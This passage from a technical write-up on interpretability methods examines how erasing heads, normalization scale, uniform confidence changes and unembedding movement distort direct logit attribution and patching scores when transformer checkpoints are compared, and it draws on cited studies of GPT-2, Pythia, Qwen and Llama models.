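They next measured DLA for the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples. When L0H2 appeared to favour one token, the erasing heads tended to counteract it (correlation −0.702), cancelling about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. About 39% remained, although later layers also removed some of L0H2's output.

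One test used four prompts chosen to make L0H2 look important. One prompt was about a cupboard and ended "either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". L0H2 had a high DLA score for "bottom" over "top", but the score barely changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The scores of four other heads with high DLA changed a great deal in the same test. L0H2 was evidently pushing towards "bottom" whatever the input, much like a constant in a value bias. This is one head in one small model, so the result shows that erasure can distort DLA but not how often.

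The direct effect has the same weakness as DLA. It subtracts A's output from the final stream but leaves B's erasure in place, as though B would have written $-w$ anyway. Activation patching reruns the later layers, so if B erases whatever A writes, replacing A's output also changes the erasure, and the net effect is close to zero. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend using activation patching alongside DLA. They also suggest averaging over prompts with different right answers, which would cancel a push towards one fixed token.

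Path patching and EAP score the two routes separately. If $w$ differs between the original and counterfactual prompts, the direct path from A to the logits can have a large effect, and the path from A through B an equally large effect of opposite sign. Both scores are accurate, but neither is evidence that A matters to the answer. A method that ranks connections by absolute value, as Syed and colleagues did, would probably keep both. Attribution patching of A as a whole adds the two routes together, and Kramár and colleagues found that when effects cancel in this way, small gradient errors become large relative to the result.

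A direct score leaves out erasure and several other downstream effects. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head can amplify an earlier head's contribution, cancel it or reverse its sign. A later MLP can also turn an output that initially favours no answer into one that does. The resulting errors are worst for heads in early layers, because more components come after them. A change in an early head's DLA is therefore weaker evidence than the same change in a late head's.

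Cancellation is also common in larger models, though it needn't come from erasure. Oskin split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual MLP neurons and attention channels (single dimensions of a head's value vectors). Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net result, so at that median the contributions supporting it total about eight times the net. With the net set to 1, if the supporting total grew by 10%, from 8 to 8.8, and the opposing total grew from 7 to 7.8, the net would still be 1. Almost every component's DLA could therefore grow in magnitude by about 10% without changing the logit.

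The changes affect a head's scores as follows. The metric is the logit difference in every row except the one for single tokens. "Tracks" means that the erasing head removes whatever the first head writes.

| Score | Multiply all writes by $a$ | Add a vector to all unembedding rows | Add all-ones vector (LayerNorm) | Move value bias to layer | Multiply value matrix by $c$, divide output matrix by $c$ | Write, then erase |
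|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA, logit difference | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| DLA, single token, not centred | Same | Changes | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Direct effect, zero baseline | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Zero ablation, later layers rerun | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Nearly same if eraser tracks |
| Activation or attribution patching from another prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Nearly same if eraser tracks |
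| Path patching or EAP from another prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Single paths change |
| Raw projection, no normalization | Times $a$ | Same | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Length of head output | Times $a$ | Same | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Length of value vectors | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Times $c$ | Can change |

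## Algebra: changes in confidence that alter scores and leave the chosen answer unchanged

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number $a$ changes a model's confidence but not its top answers, so a model that always outputs its top token produces the same text. A head's score may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the output metric.

### Multiplying every logit

A researcher can make this change by multiplying the unembedding, and any bias added after it, by $a$. If there is no such bias, multiplying the gains and biases of the final normalization does the same job, and it also works in models that reuse the unembedding as their input embedding. The probability of token $t$, whose logit was $z_t$, becomes

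$$p_t = \frac{e^{a z_t}}{\sum_k e^{a z_k}}$$

A user gets the same probabilities by setting the original model's sampling temperature to $1/a$.

Nothing before the readout has changed, so every head attends to the same words and writes the same vector. But the logit difference is now $a$ times as large in the normal run and in every patched run:

$$a\,\Delta(\text{patched}) - a\,\Delta(\text{normal}) = a\,\big[\Delta(\text{patched}) - \Delta(\text{normal})\big]$$

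When the metric is the logit difference, DLA, the direct effect, activation patching and path patching therefore all grow by a factor of $a$. Attribution patching and EAP do too, because the gradient is $a$ times as large. Using exact methods doesn't avoid this, because the patched model's logit difference actually falls by $a$ times as much.

The ranking of heads stays the same, but a fixed cut-off no longer selects the same heads. When Syed and colleagues scored connections on the two-name task, only six connections outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. If the logits doubled, the same cut-off would select every connection that previously scored beyond ±0.125. Keeping a fixed number of top connections avoids this problem.

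Heimersheim and Nanda regard the logit difference as a natural unit for transformers because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it, such as 1 in favour of "Mary", whatever the other components do. This is a good argument within one checkpoint, where the readout is fixed. Between checkpoints the readout can change, and then the same vector adds a different amount. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports probabilities alongside logits partly because models often have different absolute logit scales. Probabilities are comparable in that they always lie between 0 and 1, but attribution scores based on them also change with confidence, often in the opposite direction from scores based on logits.

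### How the metric decides the direction of the change

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, "Mary" and "John", with a logit difference of 2, and a Name Mover head contributes half of it, so the head's DLA is 1. If all the logits double, the difference rises to 4 and the DLA to 2. The probability of "Mary" rises from 0.881 to 0.982.

Now suppose the researcher uses attribution patching with a zero baseline and the log probability of "Mary" as the metric. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logit difference is $1 - p$, so the head's score is

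$$1 \times (1 - 0.881) = 0.119 \quad\text{before,}\qquad 2 \times (1 - 0.982) = 0.036 \quad\text{after.}$$

The head writes the same vector in both checkpoints, but its contribution seems to have doubled by one metric and fallen by 70% by log probability. Log probability saturates because it can't rise above zero, so a model that is already nearly certain has little to gain from any head.

The table shows how removing the head changes several metrics, with the normalization scale held fixed. The first-order values are calculated from the gradient, and the exact values by recomputing the output.

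| Metric | First-order, logit difference 2 | First-order, logit difference 4 | Exact, logit difference 2 | Exact, logit difference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fall in log probability | 0.119 | 0.036 | 0.186 | 0.109 |
| Rise in cross-entropy loss | 0.119 | 0.036 | 0.186 | 0.109 |
| Fall in probability | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.150 | 0.101 |
| KL divergence from original to patched output | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
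| Fall in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, is the negative log probability of the correct token, so it gives the same numbers as log probability with the sign reversed. For probability, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which also shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. The gradient exaggerates the fall in the score for both log probability and probability. With exact removal, the log-probability score drops by about 40% instead of 70%.

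The gradient of KL divergence at the unpatched model is always zero, so a first-order comparison would find no change in any head. The exact divergence rises by about 8%. The patch moves the logits twice as far, but the probabilities have become less sensitive to logit changes, and in this example these effects nearly cancel.

Higher confidence can either raise or lower the log-probability score. If the head always supplies half the logit difference $\Delta$, its first-order score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(1-p)$, which is largest when $\Delta$ is about 1.28 and $p$ is about 0.78. Below that point, doubling the logits can raise the score. Doubling $\Delta$ from 0.5 to 1 raises it from 0.094 to 0.134.

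A uniform change in confidence can reorder the heads. Suppose head A contributes 1 logit on a prompt where the difference is 2, and head B contributes 0.25 on a prompt where the difference is 0.5. Each contributes nothing on the other prompt. Summed over both prompts, A's log-probability score is 0.119 and B's is 0.094. After all the logits double, A's score is 0.036 and B's is 0.134. A researcher would conclude that B had overtaken A, although the heads' outputs are unchanged.

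With a full vocabulary, the ranking can change on a single prompt too. If the head adds $c_k$ to the logit of token $k$, its first-order score on the log probability of token $t$ is

$$(1 - p_t)\Big(c_t - \sum_{k \neq t} w_k\, c_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_t}$$

The weights $w_k$ divide the remaining probability among the rival tokens. Scaling up the logits concentrates these weights on the strongest rival. A head that suppresses many unlikely words then becomes less important relative to one that suppresses "John".

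Real models show the same dependence on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda ran a patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium with a prompt asking for the city of the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability, and after that layer the log probability levelled off. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects favoured the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they used random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

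The choice of metric sometimes matters less. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal vectors picked out nearly the same heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on a task about capital cities. But two metrics can identify the same important heads within one checkpoint and still give different results for whether those heads became more important in the next.

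Accuracy is the only metric in the table that uniform scaling can never affect, because the patched logits grow by the same factor and keep their order. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a score of this type, the fraction of answers that a patch flips, alongside the fractional fall in the logit difference, which it prefers as a measure of a patch's success. Uniform scaling doesn't change the fractional fall either, since $a$ cancels when one divides by the original difference. The fractional fall also registers partial effects that flip no answer.

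### Whether confidence is part of a model's function

The case for treating confidence as a nuisance is that changing the temperature can alter it without changing what the model has learned. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another, then rescaled the saved logits for "Yes" and "No". No answer changed, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost exactly as well as before. A higher temperature did make Gemma-31B's confidence match its accuracy better. On this view, a rise in a head's score that a temperature setting could undo is not evidence about how the model chooses its answers.

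However, probabilities affect what a model does whenever its output is sampled, and other software may act on them. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, built a system that looks up documents when a model's confidence in its answer is below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that triggered a lookup rose from 25% to 31% for the original Qwen3-4B, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, as a main criterion. It attributes the neglect of calibration partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

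Training can also change which answers a model is confident about, and a common factor can't do that when there are only two options. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of one Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the same mathematics problems by different methods. It tests whether confidence before any reasoning predicts which problems the model will solve, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.594. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the score was 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it failed. After distillation, in which a stronger model guides the student's own attempts word by word, it was 0.644. These models have more than two possible next tokens, so a common factor could change the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain differences this large.

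Whether to count confidence as part of a model's function depends on the claim, and either choice can be reasonable. Someone studying how a model picks "Mary" over "John" can ignore a uniform rise in confidence, but someone studying when a model hesitates can't. Even if confidence counts, a rescaled readout is a poor reason to say that any particular head's role grew, because every head's logit-difference score rises by the same factor.

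### Measured changes in confidence after training

Confidence changes a great deal in practice. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice questions in dozens of languages. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and zero when it is certain. GlobalMMLU has four options per question, so the maximum entropy is 2 bits. On this benchmark, Gemma2-2B's entropy fell from 1.787 to 0.949 bits after training on the OpenHermes dataset, while its accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%.

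To estimate roughly how this could affect attribution scores, suppose every question has the average entropy and the three losing options are equally likely. The gap between the top logit and the others would then have grown about 2.4-fold, and so would the DLA of a head that kept the same share of that gap. Huang and colleagues also trained on the same data with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct answer to the alternatives. Accuracy was almost the same, at 37.0%, but entropy fell only to 1.673, which gives a factor of about 1.2 by the same calculation. Label smoothing alone could therefore determine whether a head's score appears to double.

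Entropy on this test also fell in the other two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options, Llama's entropy rose from 0.391 to 0.435 or 0.583, depending on the training data.

The direction of the change also depends on where training starts. The next table gives calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The figures come from *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) and are for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The reinforcement learning method is GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

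| Source | Model | Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 or 0.185 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 or 0.066 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 or 0.073 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Average of seven | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
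| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the base models overconfident but made the Qwen3 models less overconfident. The Qwen3 models were already very overconfident, which Xie and colleagues attribute to earlier reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned on data that covered the tested tasks, whereas Huang and colleagues used general instructions. Cross-entropy loss pushes probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data, so it should improve calibration most when the test resembles that data. A reward for correct answers gives no incentive to match those frequencies, and it keeps pushing probability towards whichever answer scores better.

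Both groups of researchers attribute most of the drop in calibration error after GRPO to higher accuracy, so the drop doesn't mean that the models became less confident. Yaldiz and colleagues found that most confidence values remained close to 1. Their GRPO models write out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the models reach the answer token. A researcher who used log probability at that token would get a near-zero gradient, and so small scores for every head.

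Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, but not uniformly. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applied GRPO to a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and found that the entropy of the first generated word fell steadily. After one epoch on data split by reward, entropy averaged 1.52 on the high-reward group and 2.44 on the low-reward group, although some of this gap may have existed before training. The overall size of the unembedding hardly changed, so the increase in confidence didn't come simply from multiplying that matrix by $a$.

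*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy on the prompts themselves. Entropy fell more on competition mathematics, which resembled the training data, than on tests of instruction following. A correction factor estimated on one prompt set may therefore be wrong for another. Entropy can also rise slightly. *DLER* (2025) reports a few more high-entropy tokens in its own model than in its comparison model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, while another model trained for shorter reasoning had far fewer.

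Researchers have tried to undo such changes with a single temperature. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) fits a temperature that brings a post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to those of its pre-trained version. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) found that prompts on which the two versions disagree push the fitted temperature too high, so it fits only on prompts where they agree. A positive temperature cannot change which answer is most probable, so on prompts where the versions disagree, the fit can only flatten the probabilities.

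Confidence can also change through the final normalization. Baroni and colleagues removed all normalization from GPT-2 Medium by fine-tuning, and average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. This may be partly because the removal disabled "confidence neurons", which adjust the model's certainty through normalization.

### Prompts that one checkpoint gets wrong

Averages over a prompt set add another difference in scale when one checkpoint fails many of the prompts. Suppose that in both checkpoints the logit difference is 3 on every prompt the model gets right and −1 on every prompt it gets wrong, and that a head always supplies half of it. Checkpoint A gets 60% right and checkpoint B gets 95%. The average logit differences are

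$$0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 1 = 1.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 1 = 2.8$$

so the head's average DLA rises from 0.7 to 1.4. On the prompts that each checkpoint answers correctly, it is 1.5 in both. The model has improved, but the doubled average gives no information about whether the head works differently when the model succeeds.

Log probability gives failures more weight because the factor $1-p$ is large when the right answer has a low probability. With two tokens, the head's first-order score is 0.071 on each success and −0.366 on each failure. Its average is −0.10 in checkpoint A and 0.05 in checkpoint B, so by this metric the head seems to have switched from hurting the model to helping it.

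A partial remedy is to compare scores only on prompts that both checkpoints answer correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues applied a similar rule within one model, patching only between prompts that it answered correctly. But the remaining prompts are easier than average, and some of the correct answers are lucky. Gemma2-2B scored 32.6% on four-option questions. If it had picked at random whenever it couldn't solve a question, it would have solved about 10% of them and got another 22% right by chance. More than two thirds of its correct answers would then be due to chance, probably with small logit differences.

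Checkpoints with equal accuracy can also have logit gaps of different sizes. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested checkpoints of Olmo 7B on simple multiple-choice questions about colours whose answers were in the prompt. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, but the gaps between the logits of the answer letters widened substantially only with much longer training. Even the fully trained model had small gaps on harder datasets, including on questions it answered correctly.

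## Measurements of normalization and output weights before and after training

Training can change a head's DLA by changing the final normalization scale or the unembedding rows, even if the head keeps writing the same vector. How much this matters depends on the size of these changes and on how well DLA approximates the effect of removing a head.

### The gap between DLA and the exact direct effect

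Baroni and colleagues measured this approximation error in three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, an ordinary fine-tuned version, and a version without normalization. To remove normalization, they replaced the scale $\sigma$ with a fixed number in one normalization layer at a time and let the model adapt between replacements. The ordinary fine-tuned version, their control, had the same 300 training steps on the same web text but kept its normalization.

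They ran each version on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and calculated every head's DLA and direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. The error is the average disagreement between the two, divided by the average size of the direct effect:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|}$$

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
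|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Normalization removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

With a fixed scale, DLA's error is necessarily zero because the two calculations are algebraically identical. In the other two versions, the error was about half the size of a typical direct effect, with interval lower bounds of 30% and 39%.

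The fine-tuned control is the relevant result for comparing checkpoints. Its error was almost 9 points higher than the original's, but the intervals mostly overlap. If the two estimates were independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 34. Both estimates come from the same heads and text, so a paired analysis might well have given a narrower range. The figures don't establish that fine-tuning made DLA less accurate, but they also give no reason to assume that the error stays constant and cancels when a researcher subtracts one checkpoint's score from another's.

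This training was also mild. The web text resembled GPT-2's original data, and the loss on held-out text from the same source fell only from 3.10 to 3.01. Training a model to chat or reason could plausibly change the error more. A later version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, draws its conclusion about whether models need normalization only for the GPT-2 family, and the DLA comparison covers only the smallest model in that family.

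### Why removing one head rescales the others

When a researcher removes a head, the remaining stream has a new scale $\sigma'$, and the normalization applies it to every other component's contribution. Subtracting the direct effect from the DLA gives

$$\mathrm{DLA}_c - \mathrm{DE}_c = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\frac{d \cdot (x - o_c)}{\sigma}$$

The last factor is the combined DLA of everything except the head. In the earlier example, removing the Name Mover lowered the scale from 10 to 9.6, which raised the combined contribution of the other components from 2.4 to 2.5. This increase of 0.1 is the entire difference between the head's DLA and its direct effect.

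The error therefore depends mainly on the rest of the logit, and it can be larger than a minor head's DLA. Suppose a head has a DLA of only 0.05, but removing it also lowers the scale to 9.6. The error is then 0.15 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the head appears helpful by one measure and harmful by the other. Most of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads probably contribute little to any given token, which would help explain an average error of 50%. Baroni and colleagues did not find a consistent ratio of error to direct effect across samples, and the formula gives no reason to expect one.

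The formula also shows why the 49% may not apply to logit differences. Adding one vector to every unembedding row changes the error for a single token's logit but not for a logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how the normalization scale changed when they replaced the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. They did this over 1 million tokens and examined the 2% on which the head had most strongly promoted the correct answer. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text lowered the scale on 90.66% of these tokens. Using its mean output lowered the scale on 98.75%, and using zero lowered it on all of them. They tentatively suggest that components which support the same token write in similar directions, so removing one reduces the norm of the residual stream.

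Even a small change in $\sigma$ can hide a head's effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and a head supplies 0.3 of it. If removing the head makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02, the other contributions rise from 14.7 to about 14.99, and the head appears to have almost no effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that, across several models, this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They call the figure directional because the ratios varied wildly and they had to cap them between 0 and 100%. Later layers can also compensate for the missing head, which is a separate source of error.

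### A write that lowers every other score

The scale can also rise, which shrinks every head's score. Suppose fine-tuning makes the last MLP layer add a new vector to the residual stream, with a mean square of 44 and orthogonal to both the existing stream and $d$. The stream's mean square rises from 100 to 144, so the scale rises from 10 to 12. The heads' outputs are unchanged, because the last MLP comes after all of them.

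| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization scale | 10 | 12 |
| Name Mover's DLA | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| DLA of everything else | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| DLA of the new write | – | 0 |
| Direct effect of the new write | – | −0.6 |
| Logit difference | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives a score of zero to the component that caused the whole change and spreads the drop in logit difference over components whose outputs did not change. The direct effect assigns the drop correctly because it recomputes the normalization scale. The Name Mover head still supplies a third of the logit difference.

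Trained models contain neurons that work this way. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call them entropy neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*; others call them confidence neurons. They are in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, but they hardly favour any token over another. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the weights of a useless neuron should shrink. The large weights of these neurons suggested that they had an effect that the usual projection onto the unembedding does not show.

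GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in the stream that have little direct effect on the logits, and the confidence neurons write almost entirely along these. Their output increases the stream's norm, so the final normalization divides by a larger scale. This flattens the probabilities but usually leaves the top token unchanged.

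To test this, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, first with the normalization recomputed and then with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six confidence neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect on loss. They found similar neurons in several model families, in models up to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

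These neurons also respond to the prompt. When a passage repeats itself, they make the model less certain about the continuation. The scale can therefore change on one kind of prompt but not on another, so a correction estimated on general text may be wrong for a task such as the two-name prompts.

Baroni and colleagues examined the neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after training. The same three neurons best met the criteria in the original model, the ordinary fine-tuned control and the version without normalization. In the original, replacing any of them with its average raised the loss. The effect was much weaker in the control and disappeared in the version without normalization, as expected if the neurons act only through the normalization scale.

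The control result is a warning for checkpoint comparisons because it shows that 500 steps of ordinary training can leave the neurons in place but change their influence on the output, probably by changing how they move the scale that all the heads share. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their training settings were responsible. The test keeps each neuron's average output, so it can't detect the effect of a neuron that raises the scale equally on every token. The weaker result therefore doesn't mean that the average scale fell.

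*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten confidence neurons per model and found that base and post-trained models largely shared them, with very similar weights. It concluded that these neurons can't explain why post-training changes confidence. But the comparison covers only weights, and a neuron with the same weights can fire more or less strongly once earlier layers have changed. In GPT-2 Medium, the neurons were still identified as confidence neurons while their effect shrank. Ruling them out would require measuring their effect on real prompts.

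### How far the residual stream's length moves

Norms can change a great deal during pretraining, and the changes differ by layer. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracks Pythia models of 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters through checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The largest entries of the residual stream grew quickly at first, peaked and then slowly declined. They were biggest in the middle layers, while in the last layer they had shrunk almost to ordinary size by the end of training. A norm measured in the middle of the network is therefore a poor proxy for the scale at the readout.

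Many heads attend heavily to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. This token's residual vector also grows very long. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues saw its norm jump from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, both in the original model and after ordinary fine-tuning. In the version without normalization, it stayed between about 300 and 500. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise found that changing the normalization can suppress such extreme activations without removing the attention sinks. The first token's large norm thus seems to depend more on the architecture than on any particular task.

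The first token's norm doesn't enter a direct logit attribution (DLA) score at the last position, where the model predicts "Mary", but it matters when a researcher corrects scores using an average over the whole prompt. If 99 tokens have a norm of 300 and the first has 3,000, the first token doubles the mean square. The correction should use the scale at the position being scored.

Relative change in the residual stream mixes changes in length with changes in direction. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used this measure to compare checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B solving additions after supervised fine-tuning, then after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally after reinforcement learning. Dalton divided the length of the difference between two checkpoints' residual vectors by the length of the first vector. The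 last of the three layers tested changed most, especially just before the model wrote a carried digit. The preference training changed the stream much more than the reinforcement learning that followed. These figures don't show how much the normalization scale changed, because a vector that turns by about six degrees without changing length changes by 10% on this measure while $\sigma$ stays the same.

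*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports the average length of the final activation in a reward model, which gives an answer a single score instead of predicting the next word. On harmful answers, the average was 146.4 before a control round of fine-tuning and 145.6 after it. The layer that produces the score normally reads the stream after the final normalization. If it did so here, the normalization would have held the length nearly constant whatever happened to $\sigma$, so these figures would not show that the stream's length was stable before normalization.

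The weights give a stronger reason to expect changes in attention heads' outputs. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. It split each weight matrix into singular vectors, which are directions, and singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along them. Post-training multiplied nearly all the main singular values by a similar factor, usually a little below 1. In models that had learned to reason from another model's long solutions, however, the factor was consistently higher for the attention output matrix than for other matrices. He and Cao suggest multiplying this matrix by 1.4 to give reasoning training a better starting point.

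Suppose every head's output grew by 40% and nothing else changed. If attention supplied 40 of the stream's mean square of 100, at right angles to the rest, the mean square would rise to 138 and the scale to 11.8. The Name Mover's DLA would rise from 1.2 to 1.43, or 19%, because the larger shared scale cancels about half of the growth. However, a larger output matrix doesn't necessarily mean larger head outputs, since a smaller value matrix can offset it, and He and Cao found smaller value matrices in these models.

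### How far gains and unembedding rows move

During pretraining, the unembedding changes so much that early and late checkpoints effectively have different output directions. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that by step 50,000 in OLMo-7B, the cosine similarity to starting values was about 0.38 for the unembedding and 0.75 for the input embedding. In Pythia-1B, the unembedding's similarity between the first two saved checkpoints was as low as 0.79, and its rate of change settled only after about step 4,000. The unembedding's overall size can also change late in training. Conjecture observed it growing rapidly after step 20,000 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but found no consistent pattern across model sizes.

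The normalization gains move much less after pretraining. He and Cao found that post-training left the direction of each layer's gains almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of about 1 in the vast majority of cases, and changed their overall size by a factor that varied somewhat between layers. If the final normalization behaves like the ones they plotted, post-training mostly scales its gains by a common factor, which multiplies every logit and so acts like a change in confidence.

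Reinforcement learning seems to leave normalization gains almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints and counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By this count, 68.5% to 96% of parameters stayed the same after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The normalization layers received almost no updates in the two models whose layers they examined separately.

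Rounding may explain part of this. The checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. A gain in that range can change by up to about 0.004 and still round back to its old value. Such a change would alter a DLA score by less than half a per cent, so for attribution it makes little difference whether the gains stayed the same or a small update was lost in rounding.

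*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a very different count for variants of Qwen3-14B. Under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, about 98% of all parameters changed, compared with 55% of those in normalization layers. Differences in training and counting methods may explain the disagreement. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to their effect on a score, which depends on how far the weights moved and in which direction.

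For the unembedding, one can work out how large a movement has to be. If $d$ changes by a vector $\delta$ and a head's output $o$ stays the same, the head's projection changes by at most

$$\frac{|o \cdot \delta|}{|o \cdot d|} \le \frac{|\delta|}{|d|\,\cos(d,o)}$$

If the cosine between $d$ and the head's output is 0.2, a 1% movement of $d$ can change the score by up to 5%, and a 10% movement by up to 50%. A movement in a random direction would change the score far less. But during training with cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct token's row points along the normalized final stream, which contains the heads' outputs. Fine-tuning on prompts like the tested ones can therefore push $d$ towards those heads' outputs and raise their scores.

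Some measured movements are too small for this to matter. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) fine-tuned a small model that uses one table for both embedding and unembedding. Twenty sampled ordinary rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.99997 with their old values, and the table's overall size changed by less than one part in a million. If a row keeps its length, that similarity means it has moved by 0.8%. With the same cosine of 0.2, the score could change by at most 4%.

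Other training recipes move weights much further. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured the size of the weight change from base to instruction-tuned models, relative to the size of the original weights. The average was 0.006 for Mistral-v0.3, 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.110 and 0.156 for the Llama-3.2 models. These figures cover only the transformer blocks. He and Cao found that post-training disturbs the unembedding more than the other matrices, probably because the training signal reaches it directly. If $d$ moved only as much as the blocks, the limit on the change in the Name Mover's score would be 3% for Mistral-v0.3 and 55% to 78% for Llama-3.2. A change of up to 3% would hardly affect a comparison, but the Llama-3.2 limits are high enough that the change in $d$ could account for an apparent 50% rise in a head's contribution.

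*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found a similar contrast in the unembedding itself. In Gemma-2-2B, the 30 leading singular directions picked out the same groups of tokens before and after instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions that had picked out brackets and punctuation now picked out words in Turkish, Korean and English. The new word lists may greatly exaggerate how far the individual rows moved, because a tiny change in the matrix can rotate two directions into each other when their singular values are nearly equal. For a study of "Mary" and "John", it is safer to compute $d$ in both checkpoints and compare its length and direction.

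## Experiments comparing gradient estimates with exact patching

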